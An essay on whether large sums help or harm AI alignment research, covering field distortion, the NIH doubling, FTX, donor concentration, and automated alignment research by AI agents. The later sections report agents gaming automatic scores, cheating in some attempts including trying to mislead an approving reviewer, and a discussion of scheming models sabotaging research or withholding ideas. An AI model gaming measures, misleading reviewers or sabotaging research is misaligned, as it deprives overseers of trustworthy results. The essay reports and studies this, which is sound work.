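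Managers become scarce in much the same way when an organisation expands. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity with $68 million from Coefficient over three years. If a laboratory with 25 researchers and five managers tripled to 75 researchers and 15 managers, and promoted all ten new managers from among its researchers, only 15 of the original 25 would still be doing research, alongside 60 newcomers. The laboratory could avoid this by hiring managers from technology companies, which works well for budgets and recruitment but less well for deciding what to study.

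John Wentworth objected in a comment on the 2021 post that alignment organisations couldn't absorb many more people because nobody understood the problem well enough to split it among many people. The post's author replied that he had questions about existing language models that he had no time to test, enough to keep perhaps one assistant busy. The exchange suggests that the limit depends on the kind of work. An experienced researcher can hand a newcomer an experiment much more easily than the job of working out what the problem is. A large budget will therefore expand experimental work more easily than conceptual work, regardless of which the field needs more.

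### Project Tailwind and the search for founders

Project Tailwind is Coefficient Giving's attempt to get people to start new organisations, which would create more places for researchers. Coefficient describes top talent as the bottleneck. Besides its open call, it is using talent scouts, offering a bounty for referrals that lead to a successful founder, and holding pitch days with other organisations. It also promises salaries that can compete for the best people, and says that concerns about pay can usually be resolved.

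Coefficient gives the money in stages. The first grant, of up to $2 million, lasts 9 to 18 months, and the second, of up to $20 million, lasts 18 to 36 months. Exceptional teams can get $200 million or more. Teams that do well can ask for the next stage early, perhaps after three months. Coefficient would need to fund 50 new organisations at $20 million each to spend $1 billion.

Funders can partly make up for poor foresight by funding in stages. Suppose a funder gives 20 teams $1 million each, watches them for a year, and then gives the best four $15 million each. It spends $80 million, compared with $300 million if it had given all 20 the larger sum. During that year it can see whether a team hires good people, finishes what it promised and builds something that others use, but probably not whether the team has made a catastrophe less likely. Coefficient Giving tells applicants that feedback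 will be limited and that the outcome they are working towards is "nearly impossible to measure".

Coefficient expects to find many of its founders among people now at frontier labs. Some of them would probably do more good running their own organisations, as Coefficient hopes. But people with the experience to found an organisation often supervise junior staff, who will need new mentors when their supervisors leave.

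## When large sums harm a research field

The argument's third premise is that money does no offsetting harm. A lab that loses a mentor to a new organisation can often hire a replacement. Distortion is harder to repair. It occurs when money changes what a field studies, rewards or says in a way that lowers the value of the work.

Wasting money does not by itself harm a field. If a foundation pays for 100 useless papers that nobody reads, it loses its money, but everyone else's research is as good as before. If a good researcher drops a promising idea to write such papers because they now attract grants, the field loses something it had. It also loses if she continues her work but nobody can find her results among all the others.

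A rough formula shows how much distortion it takes to leave a field worse off. Suppose a field produces G units of good work a year. New money pays for A more units of work, of which a share s is good. Distortion then destroys or buries a share d of all the good work, old and new. The field produces (1 − d)(G + sA), which is less than G if

d > sA / (G + sA)

Suppose a field already produces 100 units of good work (G) and new money adds 900 units of work of any quality (A). If 5 per cent of the new work is good, the total good work rises to 145 units, and the field ends up worse off only if distortion removes more than 31 per cent of that total. If only 1 per cent is good, a loss of more than 8 per cent is enough. Weak new work doesn't make the money harmful by itself, but the weaker it is, the less distortion it takes to leave the field worse off.

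### Wentworth's argument

In the 2023 discussion of *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, someone asked why so few people were requesting public money for alignment. John Wentworth answered that he would rather the field had no funding than public funding. When another participant asked how $100 billion a year could slow progress, Wentworth explained by comparing alignment with cancer research.

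Wentworth imagined a politician declaring war on cancer and spending heavily without knowing which research deserved the money. Cancer drugs do worse in clinical trials than drugs for other diseases. After looking at a chart of success rates, Wentworth thought it plausible that a tenth of the funding would bring roughly the same benefits. That would only be waste, and the chart is weak evidence for it. Cancer may simply be harder to treat, or companies with more money may test more drugs that are unlikely to succeed, a few of which work.

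His next steps concern distortion. Wentworth thinks that typical researchers decide which ideas spread in a technical field, even if the best researchers know better. In psychology, he said, the best people knew enough statistics to recognise a bad study, but the typical psychologist didn't, so studies that later failed to replicate became famous. He expected $100 billion to do the following to alignment:

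1. It would attract a flood of people whose projects were alignment in name only, and they would soon make up more than 90 per cent of the field.
2. Their standards would decide which work won attention, and newcomers would learn those standards.
3. Funders who consulted the field's experts would be consulting these people, so later grants would pay for more of the same.

Researchers doing useful work would then have to discover the real problems for themselves and find ways around the funding system to get paid.

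At $250,000 each, $100 billion would pay 400,000 researchers for a year, nearly 300 times Abramovitch's estimate of the number of people in AI safety. But newcomers would be the majority once there were more than 1,400 of them, and funding that many would take only about $350 million a year, roughly a third of what Coefficient planned to spend on AI in 2026. Whether that harmed the field would depend on where the newcomers learned their standards. A fellow who works with an experienced mentor for three months picks up some of the mentor's standards, but a professor who renames an existing project to win a grant doesn't have to change anything else.

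Other participants disputed nearly every step. One pointed out that inefficient systems can still achieve a lot, and that 300 perfectly coordinated people would make much less progress against cancer than today's huge field. Wentworth replied that he thought hobbyists would outperform a field funded by politicians, but not the alignment field as it was, because its private donors understood the problem well enough to pick out useful work. Politicians would either spend for political reasons or defer to the consensus of experts, which would bring back the problem of the typical researcher.

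Several people answered that the problem was how funders give out money, not where it comes from. Universities support plenty of specialised, long-term research that no politician understands. One participant had the impression that private funders in AI safety also relied mostly on superficial markers, and thought that spreading money more evenly would probably be about as good. Another said that the size of the budget and the difficulty of the subject mattered more than who paid, and that alignment was still a smaller field than linguistics.

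One participant offered French mathematics as a counterexample. France pays for an unusually large number of permanent research posts, and by this person's count its mathematicians had won 13 of 66 Fields medals, against 15 for the far more populous United States. Wentworth's own research looks more like mathematics than cancer research, but another participant objected that a valid proof about alignment may have nothing to do with real AI systems. The French example is more useful as a guide to how to pay researchers. Those with permanent jobs don't have to follow fashion to win their next grant, which would weaken the third step of Wentworth's argument even in a field where nobody can check the results.

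Someone else pointed out that machine learning still makes progress despite being a huge field with a lot of public money. Its researchers can test whether a method works, and its main conferences reject about three-quarters of the papers they receive. Cancer researchers have clinical trials, so some good treatments get through however much bad research surrounds them. Wentworth replied that alignment lacks a reliable test of what works where it matters most. If people can see a danger coming and test for it, they will probably deal with it anyway. A field that rewards testable work will therefore neglect the worst dangers. That could happen in a small field too, but a large budget makes it more likely, because funders with a lot to spend favour projects they can evaluate quickly.

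Wentworth's conclusion was more cautious than his opening remark. He was confident that the benefits of a huge, poorly directed budget would be at most a tenth of what they would be if they grew in proportion to spending, but he was unsure whether distortion alone would make the total effect negative. He expected net harm mainly because public money would also speed up the development of more powerful AI. Without that effect, spending a hundred times as much to achieve ten times as much would be extremely wasteful but still an improvement.

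### Crowded fields

Wentworth's examples were anecdotes, but Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, tested a related idea on 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. They suspected that when too many papers appear at once, overloaded readers and reviewers fall back on work they already know, so authors tie their ideas to famous papers to get noticed. In their account, new ideas also compete with each other, so none gets enough attention to change the field.

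Chu and Evans compared years in which a field published few papers with years in which it published many. They counted a paper as disruptive if later authors tended to cite it but not the earlier work it drew on. The last row of the table is calculated from their percentages by multiplication.

| Papers the field publishes in a year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers that are disruptive | 49% | 27% | 13% |
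| Share that rank among the most disruptive 5% of all papers | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Number of such highly disruptive papers | 88 | 360 | 600 |

The leading papers were also harder to displace in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

A typical paper in a very large field is much less likely to change anything, but larger fields still produce more highly disruptive papers. When a field grows a hundredfold, the number of these papers rises about sevenfold. Most of the growth is wasted, but the field still gains. This is roughly what Wentworth expected, with gains more than ten times smaller than proportional growth would give.

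Another of their findings comes closer to showing distortion. A typical 1980 paper that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1 per cent of its field took about nine years to get there in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in a field with 100,000. Ideas that readers need time to appreciate seem to have little chance in a crowded field, and alignment's conceptual work depends more than most research on readers taking time to judge it.

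Citations measure attention, though, not truth or usefulness, and crowding may not be the cause. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider another explanation, that young fields try many directions, settle on a fruitful one, and grow because of it. Field size still mattered after they accounted for the passage of time, but they could not rule this explanation out. They also found that veteran researchers cited the famous papers more as their fields grew. If crowding is responsible, it can affect experienced people as well as newcomers, so selecting recruits carefully wouldn't fully prevent it. Alignment is probably still far from this problem, since its 1,400 people are unlikely to publish close to 100,000 papers a year.

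### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, the US Congress raised the NIH's budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an increase of 66 per cent after adjusting for the rising cost of research. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* reports that the size and speed of the increase surprised biomedical researchers. The budget then levelled off, and by 2007 inflation had reduced its real value to 6.6 per cent below its 2004 level.

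The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen reviewed the episode in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008). American laboratories published more biomedical papers each year during the boom, but the number did not grow much faster than it had before. Freeman and Van Reenen thought a slower increase in funding would probably have achieved more, though they could not tell how much it would have achieved. The worst damage came when funding stopped growing.

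A model that economists use for business investment can explain why research jobs become scarce when funding stops growing. With a growing budget, employers fill new posts as well as replacing people who leave, but with a steady one they only replace leavers. Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers doubles in five years, and 5 per cent of them leave each year. In the fifth year employers hire about 350 people. If the budget then stays level, they hire 100 the year after. Openings fall by more than two-thirds even though nobody has cut the budget, while students attracted by the boom are still finishing their training.

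Something like this happened in American biomedicine. The funding boom paid for many more postdoctoral researchers, whose posts are temporary, but *Are Graduate Students Rational?* reports that permanent faculty posts did not increase with them. Between 2003 and 2006 the NIH cut the number of new awards by 20 per cent while applications kept rising. By 2007 a successful researcher was submitting about two proposals for each award. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* reports that the shortage lasted. About 60,000 people applied for project grants in the five years to 2003 and nearly 90,000 in the five years to 2015, but the number who won one stayed at about 27,500, so the share of applicants who succeeded fell from 46 to 31 per cent.

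Writing a second proposal takes time away from research that was already going well. Freeman and Van Reenen also thought the squeeze might push scientists away from big questions and towards manageable, fashionable ones that reviewers would support. Both effects count as distortion. In *Doubling Down*, Sampat (2023) calls the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best" and adds that the money did little to fix older problems, such as reviewers' dislike of unusual ideas.

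A more direct test suggests that the boom itself made scientists cautious. In *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, Lerchenmueller (2018) studied 14,547 scientists. He compared those who won their first major NIH grant before the doubling, and those who won theirs towards the end of it, with similar scientists who had not yet won one. Relative to these comparison groups, the later winners published 14 per cent fewer papers in the five years after the grant than the earlier winners had. Their papers also received 16 per cent fewer citations and were 9 per cent less novel, measured by how often they combined scientific content in new ways. The declines were 1.7 to 3 times as large among the most capable fifth of scientists as among the rest. Lerchenmueller concluded that leading scientists chose safer projects once money became easier to get.

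If he is right, extra money made the best researchers less adventurous, which is the kind of distortion alignment donors should fear most. But the later winners did much of their work after the doubling had ended, so they may have avoided risks because they expected money to be scarce, not because it was plentiful. The comparison scientists may also have done better in the later period, since a richer NIH gave them other ways to fund their research. That would shrink the winners' lead even if the winners had not changed.

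Alignment's main donor is a foundation and can save money, whereas the NIH must spend each year's budget within the year. The money that Muehlhauser regretted not spending could keep laboratories open after a crash.

### Old work under a new name

Relabelling, the first step in Wentworth's argument, has a well-known precedent in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few billionths of a metre across. Soon after Congress set aside $2.4 billion for a national programme, Eric Drexler complained in *nano a gigantic label* (2003) that the word had become "little more than a marketing term", which scientists were applying to work they had been doing for decades. Drexler had a personal reason to resent this, because he had helped to make the word famous and had used it for machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Many chemists doubted that such machines were feasible, and whether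 science lost anything when the word's meaning changed depends on whether they were.

Auditors later measured relabelling in research on nanotechnology's health, safety and environmental risks, a part of the field that resembles AI safety. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, looked at 119 projects that five agencies had listed as such research. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) reports that 22 were mainly about something else and accounted for about $7 million of the $37 million the government said it had spent on this research in 2006. Many of the 22 explored how nanotechnology could clean up pollution or detect hazards. GAO found no sign that the projects had been mislabelled to attract money. The official categories had no better place for them, and the total also left out some genuine research on risks.

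Reported spending on the risks of nanotechnology rose from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010. GAO (2012) reviewed projects from 2010 and found 18 per cent that it could not clearly classify as mainly about risks. An earlier audit found that 18 per cent of 2006 projects were mislabelled. The two audits applied slightly different tests, but there is no sign that relabelling grew as the money more than doubled, and both figures are far below the 90 per cent Wentworth predicted for alignment.

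But nanotechnology is an easier case, because GAO only had to judge a project's topic, not its quality. In alignment even the topic can be ambiguous, because many methods that make a chatbot safer also make it a better product. A company or professor could honestly describe the same project as safety research to one funder and as product development to another. Such projects do harm when they lead donors to believe that somebody is already working on a neglected problem.

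### Why fast money worked for Covid-19 vaccines

A sudden, large increase in funding doesn't have to harm research, and can greatly speed it up. Governments committed billions of dollars to Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, and the first ones passed large trials within a year of the virus's discovery. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of about 44,000 people, 162 people given a placebo fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 8 given the vaccine.

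One reason is that the trials showed everyone within months which vaccines worked, and regulators decided what counted as success, so it didn't matter what the typical vaccine researcher found impressive. Researchers had also worked for many years on coronaviruses and on messenger RNA, the molecule in the Pfizer vaccine, so most of the new money could go to trials and factories instead of the search for a basic idea. Large companies already employed people who knew how to run both. The US government backed several types of vaccine so that the effort could survive if one type failed. It also promised to buy doses, which gave companies a reason to deliver vaccines and not just papers.

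Sampat counts this effort and medical research in the Second World War among the rare cases in which public money paid for applied biomedical work. Neither ran mainly through the NIH. Vaccine developers needed to deliver a product once and did not have to find permanent careers for twice as many scientists.

Alignment funders could copy part of this for problems they can define. They could promise to pay for any method that finds hidden aims that independent testers have planted in a model, and back several unrelated approaches at once. But today's models may differ greatly from more capable ones, whereas volunteers in a vaccine trial are much like the people who later take the vaccine. And nobody can yet name a technique that would do for controlling an AI able to overpower people what messenger RNA did for vaccines.

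### FTX's Future Fund

AI safety has already been through one boom and bust. In 2022, before FTX collapsed, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, reviewed the movement's new wealth in *EA and the current funding situation*. Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's chief executive, had an estimated fortune of $24 billion and intended to give away nearly all of it. The Future Fund, which paid for work on AI among other causes, aimed to give between $100 million and $1 billion that year. It rejected more than 95 per cent of the applications to its open call. An open call from a rich new funder will attract many applicants with little chance, so the fund could reject that many and still have the low bar it had a reputation for.

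MacAskill worried that people would come to believe whatever helped them get funding, and that some worldviews would spread because donors liked them. He thought excessive deference to people with a reputation for brilliance was probably a bigger danger. One of his remedies was to have more people make decisions, as in the Future Fund's regranting programme, which let outsiders choose recipients for some of its money. But the money still came from a single source, so when FTX failed in November 2022, they all ran out of money to grant at once.

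Some grants never arrived. A participant in the *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* discussion said that organisations that had received theirs were sometimes afraid to spend the money in case FTX's creditors reclaimed it. Other funders covered only part of the gap, and they had more applicants than before because the boom had attracted so many people. Someone recalling the episode in 2026 guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made costly career changes they would not have made without FTX's money.

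That is only a guess, and nobody has measured what the boom did to the quality of research. The same participant thought the Future Fund had paid for some projects that deserved no funding, but also for some very good ones whose founders lacked connections or wrote poor proposals. The clearest damage came when the money suddenly stopped, as it had at the NIH. MacAskill had mentioned that a crash at FTX could shrink the movement's funds considerably, but thought it would be a mistake to treat FTX's success as a fluke.

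### One main funder

Relying on a single donor can distort a field even if the donor never goes bankrupt. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in January 2025 that many AI safety organisations got about 80 per cent of their budgets from Good Ventures. If Good Ventures dropped one of these organisations, its other donors would have to give about five times as much to maintain its budget.

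Good Ventures has stopped funding whole categories of work. Todd listed many right-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside the United States, research on whether digital minds can have experiences, and organisations in the community around the forum LessWrong, including MIRI. Each decision may have been right, but such decisions give applicants a reason to propose what the main funder likes, and perhaps to keep their criticism to themselves, though nobody knows how many do.

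Other funders offer less protection than one might expect from their number. Participants in the 2023 discussion estimated that Open Philanthropy provided between 40 per cent and two-thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's money, although the fund chose its grants independently. The commenter from FAR AI thought Open Philanthropy tried hard not to abuse its position, for instance by giving final grants to organisations it stopped supporting, but still considered the dependence unhealthy. Coefficient has itself asked for more independent donors. It estimated that the projects it recommends to other donors do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' least valuable AI safety grants, because Good Ventures is badly placed to fund those projects.

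More funders would also let more bad projects through. Suppose ten funders judge proposals independently, and each rejects a worthless one 90 per cent of the time. At least one of them will still accept it 65 per cent of the time. A good but unusual proposal that each funder would accept only 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of being funded, compared with 30 per cent under a single funder. Whether the extra good projects justify the extra bad ones depends on whether bad projects only waste money or also make good ones harder to notice. If Wentworth is right, a single well-informed funder may protect the field from bad projects, but if that funder has a blind spot, the whole field will have it too.

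### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Much of the future funding for alignment research may come from people with fortunes in the companies that alignment researchers scrutinise. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns shares worth more than $20 billion, and that its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion. Legal experts told NPR that shareholder pressure could cloud safety decisions, such as whether to delay a risky model. A trust meant to protect the company's mission appoints four of its seven directors, but the co-founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders backs them.

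The same pressure could affect how these people give. A critic of Anthropic worried on the Effective Altruism Forum that their donations would go overwhelmingly to technical research that suits the AI industry, while people who want to stop the development of superhuman AI would lose influence. A nonprofit that depends on Anthropic's employees may soften a report about the company without being asked. But many of these employees joined Anthropic because they feared what AI might do, and some may fund its critics for the same reason. Most of the money has yet to be donated, so it is too early to know how they will give.

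Even a donor who wants nothing for herself has a conflict of interest, because a higher share price means more money for good causes. Canelakes gives two values for Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts combined. Both are about $1.64 billion for every dollar of the share price. The last three values below are that rate multiplied by later share prices.

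| Date in 2026 | Share price | Approximate value of the fund, pledges and match |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, early trading | $95 | $156 billion |
| 23 November, close | $87.64 | $144 billion |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | $121 billion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $175 billion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $199 billion |

If an evaluator's warning delayed a model and cut the early December price by 5 per cent, these charitable holdings would lose about $10 billion, roughly ten times what Coefficient planned to spend on AI in 2026. A donor could sincerely believe the warning did more harm than good.

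The table also shows how unstable the money is. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reported the fall on 24 November, five days after the shares began trading. *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (finanzen.at, 2026) puts the low a day later. By 3 December the price had reached its highest close yet, but *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) reports that it slipped about 3 per cent overnight on news that OpenAI was missing its revenue target. Bad news about one lab can therefore reduce the charitable wealth of people at another. The shares don't always move with the market. On 23 November they fell while the Nasdaq rose about 6 per cent.

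Swings like these do little harm while the stock is locked up, as long as nobody has made promises based on a high price. The risk begins when nonprofits hire people for several years with money that still depends on one company's shares. Donors can avoid this by selling some shares as soon as they can and setting aside enough cash to cover the whole grant. They would miss out on gains if the price kept rising, but their recipients would not have to lay off researchers if it fell.

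### Political money

A private foundation such as Good Ventures cannot legally fund election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying, so political money for AI safety has to come mostly from individuals and companies. In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht thinks newly rich lab employees could improve American AI policy by supporting serious politicians in both parties. But he warns that money that flows "too narrowly and visibly" provokes opponents and makes the subject look suspect. He had already seen candidates avoid talking about AI after the industry spent heavily on elections.

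Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have written the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the government's centre for testing AI. In exchange, it would have overridden many other state laws on AI development. Leading AI safety groups rejected it. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht says these ignored the bill's safety measures and linked its limits on state law to murders and school shootings.

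Leicht accepts that the groups had reasons. They expected a better deal later, and they had allies, such as trade unions and child safety campaigners, who would never have accepted this one. He objects to the lack of alternatives. When only a few organisations can use political money, donors with other views end up paying for the same strategy, and politicians who care about safety learn that they will face attack advertisements if they propose a compromise. Americans for Responsible Innovation is connected to the Public First network, and Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to that network's Public First Action, according to Canelakes.

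Leicht admits that he liked the bill and that it would probably have failed anyway. He doesn't show that money caused the groups to oppose it, or that any politician stayed silent because of the advertisements. His warning is still relevant to researchers. If the public comes to see AI safety as one side's cause, lawmakers on the other side may dismiss a sound experiment because of who paid for it. Researchers can't prevent that by doing better experiments, and they may have had no say in the campaign.

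### When harm is likelier

Rapid growth makes harm more likely because researchers learn standards from more experienced colleagues. If a field grows by a factor of g each year and nobody leaves, the share of researchers with less than two years' experience is 1 − 1/g². AI safety has grown by perhaps 37 per cent a year since 2022, so nearly half of its researchers would be that new. If the field tripled every year, the share would be 89 per cent, and the kind of crowd Wentworth describes would run the field unless the newcomers already had good judgement.

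Rapid growth in funding is more dangerous when a field has few funders, because one donor can both start a boom and end it, as FTX did in nine months. Several donors with separate fortunes are less likely to run out of money at the same time, but ten donors who all own Anthropic shares would not give a laboratory much more security than one.

Weak feedback makes the damage hard to notice and undo. Bad standards eventually produce visible failures where researchers can run decisive tests, but they may not in conceptual alignment work, so funders have reason to expand conceptual work more slowly than experimental work. However, if funders simply favour experiments, they create the bias Wentworth described, in which the field neglects whatever it cannot test. Giving a small number of conceptual researchers long, secure posts, as in the French model, would avoid some of this without requiring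 anyone to judge each year's output.

Relabelling does the most harm when applicants can get a grant just by renaming their project. A funder can ask applicants what they would do without the money and compare the answer with their published work. If the project would go ahead anyway under another name, the grant buys little or no additional safety research. These checks take time, and reviewers have less time for each proposal when a budget doubles within a year.

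## Buying research labour from AI systems

A funder would need fewer such checks if it could buy research without hiring a researcher. AI agents, which are models that work towards a goal for hours by writing and running code, already do parts of an alignment researcher's job. According to the newest argument for fungibility, a laboratory that cannot find another researcher can buy computing time on these models instead.

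Buying research labour from AI systems raises the elasticity of substitution, σ, in the formula for research output, so a laboratory gains more from extra money even with the same number of researchers. The supply of labour would also respond to money almost at once, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model. When the money ran out, there would be no generation of young researchers looking for jobs.

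### Resolution's $160 million

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is a large bet on this idea. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Coefficient committed the money in July 2026, when the nonprofit was about a month old. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, founded Resolution with people from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, which uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn.

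The grant guarantees Resolution $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Resolution will spend the money on researchers, on tokens (the small pieces of text that companies count to charge for use of their models) and on processors for small and medium-sized experiments. It doesn't plan any large training runs. It will also give a small part of the guaranteed money to others as grants.

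When it launched, Resolution hoped to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. If it averages 40 people over those two years at $500,000 a year each, staff would cost $40 million, leaving $68 million of the guaranteed money for computing and everything else. That salary figure is double the one used earlier because Resolution promises to pay well above nonprofit norms. Resolution expected most of its impact to come from automating research. If it could show that agents can pursue many investigations at once, it planned to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100 million to $150 million. That would be $1 billion or more, about what Coefficient planned to spend on all its AI work in 2026.

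Resolution wants better grounds for trusting an AI than good behaviour in tests. One method it studies is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help someone judge an answer. Game theory might show that the safe strategy is stable once both sides have found it, but this only helps if training leads them to it, and checking that takes learning theory and experiments. Resolution thinks this mix of theory and experiment suits automation because a false result has to survive both a mathematical check and an experiment. Much of the early work will be mundane, such as writing instructions for coding agents and having one company's model check another's.

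People will still choose the problems because, in Resolution's view, models did not yet have the best researchers' sense of which theorems to prove, which definitions to use or which experiments to run. Resolution is therefore recruiting experienced researchers, which it admits may worsen the shortage of people able to found other organisations. It doesn't plan to hire newcomers who need a lot of mentoring. Under this plan, AI labour mostly replaces junior staff, who are already plentiful in alignment, and makes senior staff more valuable. If other laboratories do the same, fewer juniors will get the experience they need to become senior.

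### What agents have achieved so far

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from them. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents came up with their methods, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work.

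The agents progressed faster when each had a different starting direction. Without one, they soon settled on the same few approaches. The researchers tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, and one worked on both mathematics and programming while the other failed on programming. When they tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected they had applied it badly, but a method that works on small models may also depend on some quirk of those models.

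*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader test with Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked for up to 48 hours on each of ten known faults of AI models, such as deception, revealing private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each agent proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, saw the score and tried again. The best methods closed between 26 per cent (sycophancy) and 96 per cent (exploiting loopholes in a task's goal) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

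For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts at each fault. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' results, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from made no difference, although starting directions had helped the agents in the earlier study. The newer model may need less guidance, or the tasks may have been easier to start on.

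Another of their experiments is more relevant to advanced models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65 per cent of the gap on safety audits, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72 per cent in the released version. The audits covered only the ten faults, so they don't show that the two versions were about equally safe in general.

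### A researcher's yearly cost in agent-hours

Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Someone working 2,000 hours a year at that rate would cost $300,000, close to the $250,000 used earlier. The same money would buy many more hours of an agent's work.

| Labour | Price per hour | Hours for $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues | $150 | 2,000 |
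| Agents, including computing for experiments, from Wen and colleagues | $22 | about 13,600 |
| Agents, model use only, from Chen and colleagues | about $4 | about 75,000 |

The $22 is the better price because the $4 leaves out the cost of the processors the agents used to train models. At $22, the money that one researcher costs in a year would pay for one or two agents running day and night for that year. The same money would pay for the whole nine-agent study, which cost about $18,000, sixteen times.

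However, an hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's. If the two researchers in that study worked eight hours a day for seven days, their 112 hours would have cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, nearly as much as the agents' 800 hours. The agents got a much better result for similar money. But the researchers were only tuning existing methods, and might have done better if they had spent the week inventing new ones.

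Supervision adds to the price. If a researcher spends six minutes checking each agent-hour, the agent-hour costs another $15, or $37 in all, still only a quarter of the price of a researcher's hour. Finding enough people to do the checking is harder. If Resolution spends $50 million on agents at $22 an hour, it gets about 2.3 million agent-hours, and checking them at six minutes each would take 114 people working full time. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff, who also have to decide what the agents should work on.

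### When checking is the scarce input

Both studies used tasks with an automatic score, so nobody had to read each result to judge it. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research was moving from having and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can pursue without exploiting them. Designing such measures takes skill. In one of the team's tests, the agents had to judge whether answers to mathematics problems were correct. They found that the most common answer was usually correct, so they could score well without solving the problem the researchers cared about. On programming problems, the agents worked out which AI model had written each solution and used that to guess whether it was correct.

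If a fifth of a researcher's work is judgement that no agent can take over, even free and instant help with the rest can make her at most five times as productive. Beyond that point, more tokens won't help unless she finds faster ways to judge. A large token budget could also push the field towards easily checked work even more strongly than grantmakers do.

Undetected errors could do more harm than wasted tokens. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which developers first confirm that their agents have no hidden aims, then have them do large amounts of alignment research. They warn that even well-meaning agents could make mistakes that nobody catches on tasks that people find hard to supervise. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. A large number of reassuring but mistaken papers might then lead a developer to release a dangerous system that it would have held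 back without them.

Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research gives a more hopeful answer. He would automate experiments and mathematics first, then use that research to improve the checks for conceptual work. Agents could run many experiments on whether AI assistance helps people spot flaws in arguments, or on whether a model trained on checkable tasks stays reliable on uncheckable ones. It is unclear how well this would work. Carlsmith doubts that it would help the average online gig worker evaluate new work in string theory, and the best human experts may have similar trouble evaluating research on superintelligence.

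He is also somewhat reassured that many other kinds of research are hard to evaluate, because companies that want AI to do science will have to solve some of the same problems, and they have a lot of money. But they may solve them too late for alignment, and mistakes in other fields are usually less serious.

### When the researcher may be misaligned

Carlsmith treats deliberate sabotage as a separate danger. A model that secretly sought power could put flaws into its alignment research, or hold back good ideas while appearing to do its best. It would put the flaws where reviewers were least likely to look, whereas ordinary mistakes fall more or less anywhere. Using several models from different companies would help against ordinary mistakes, but it would help against sabotage only if the models weren't cooperating.

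Monitors found the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the cheating affected the reported methods. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and the count excludes any cheating the monitors missed.

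Carlsmith argues that people may be able to build an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, even if they can't build a safe superintelligence on their own. He is responding to the objection that using AI to align AI is circular, because people would already need a trustworthy AI to do the work. In his view, the AI researcher is no harder to build than the safe superintelligence. Such models might not scheme at all, or developers might detect and prevent scheming. He also considers getting good research out of a model that is scheming, but he finds the idea frightening and thinks it would require very good ways of checking the research.

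His argument depends on there being a period when models are good enough to do the research and people can still trust them. Resolution isn't sure there will be one. It thinks that AI that can match human abilities in general can also do alignment research, but that models might become misaligned first. A failed attempt could still be useful if it produced convincing evidence of danger, and producing such evidence is one of Resolution's aims.

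### The same tools speed up everyone else

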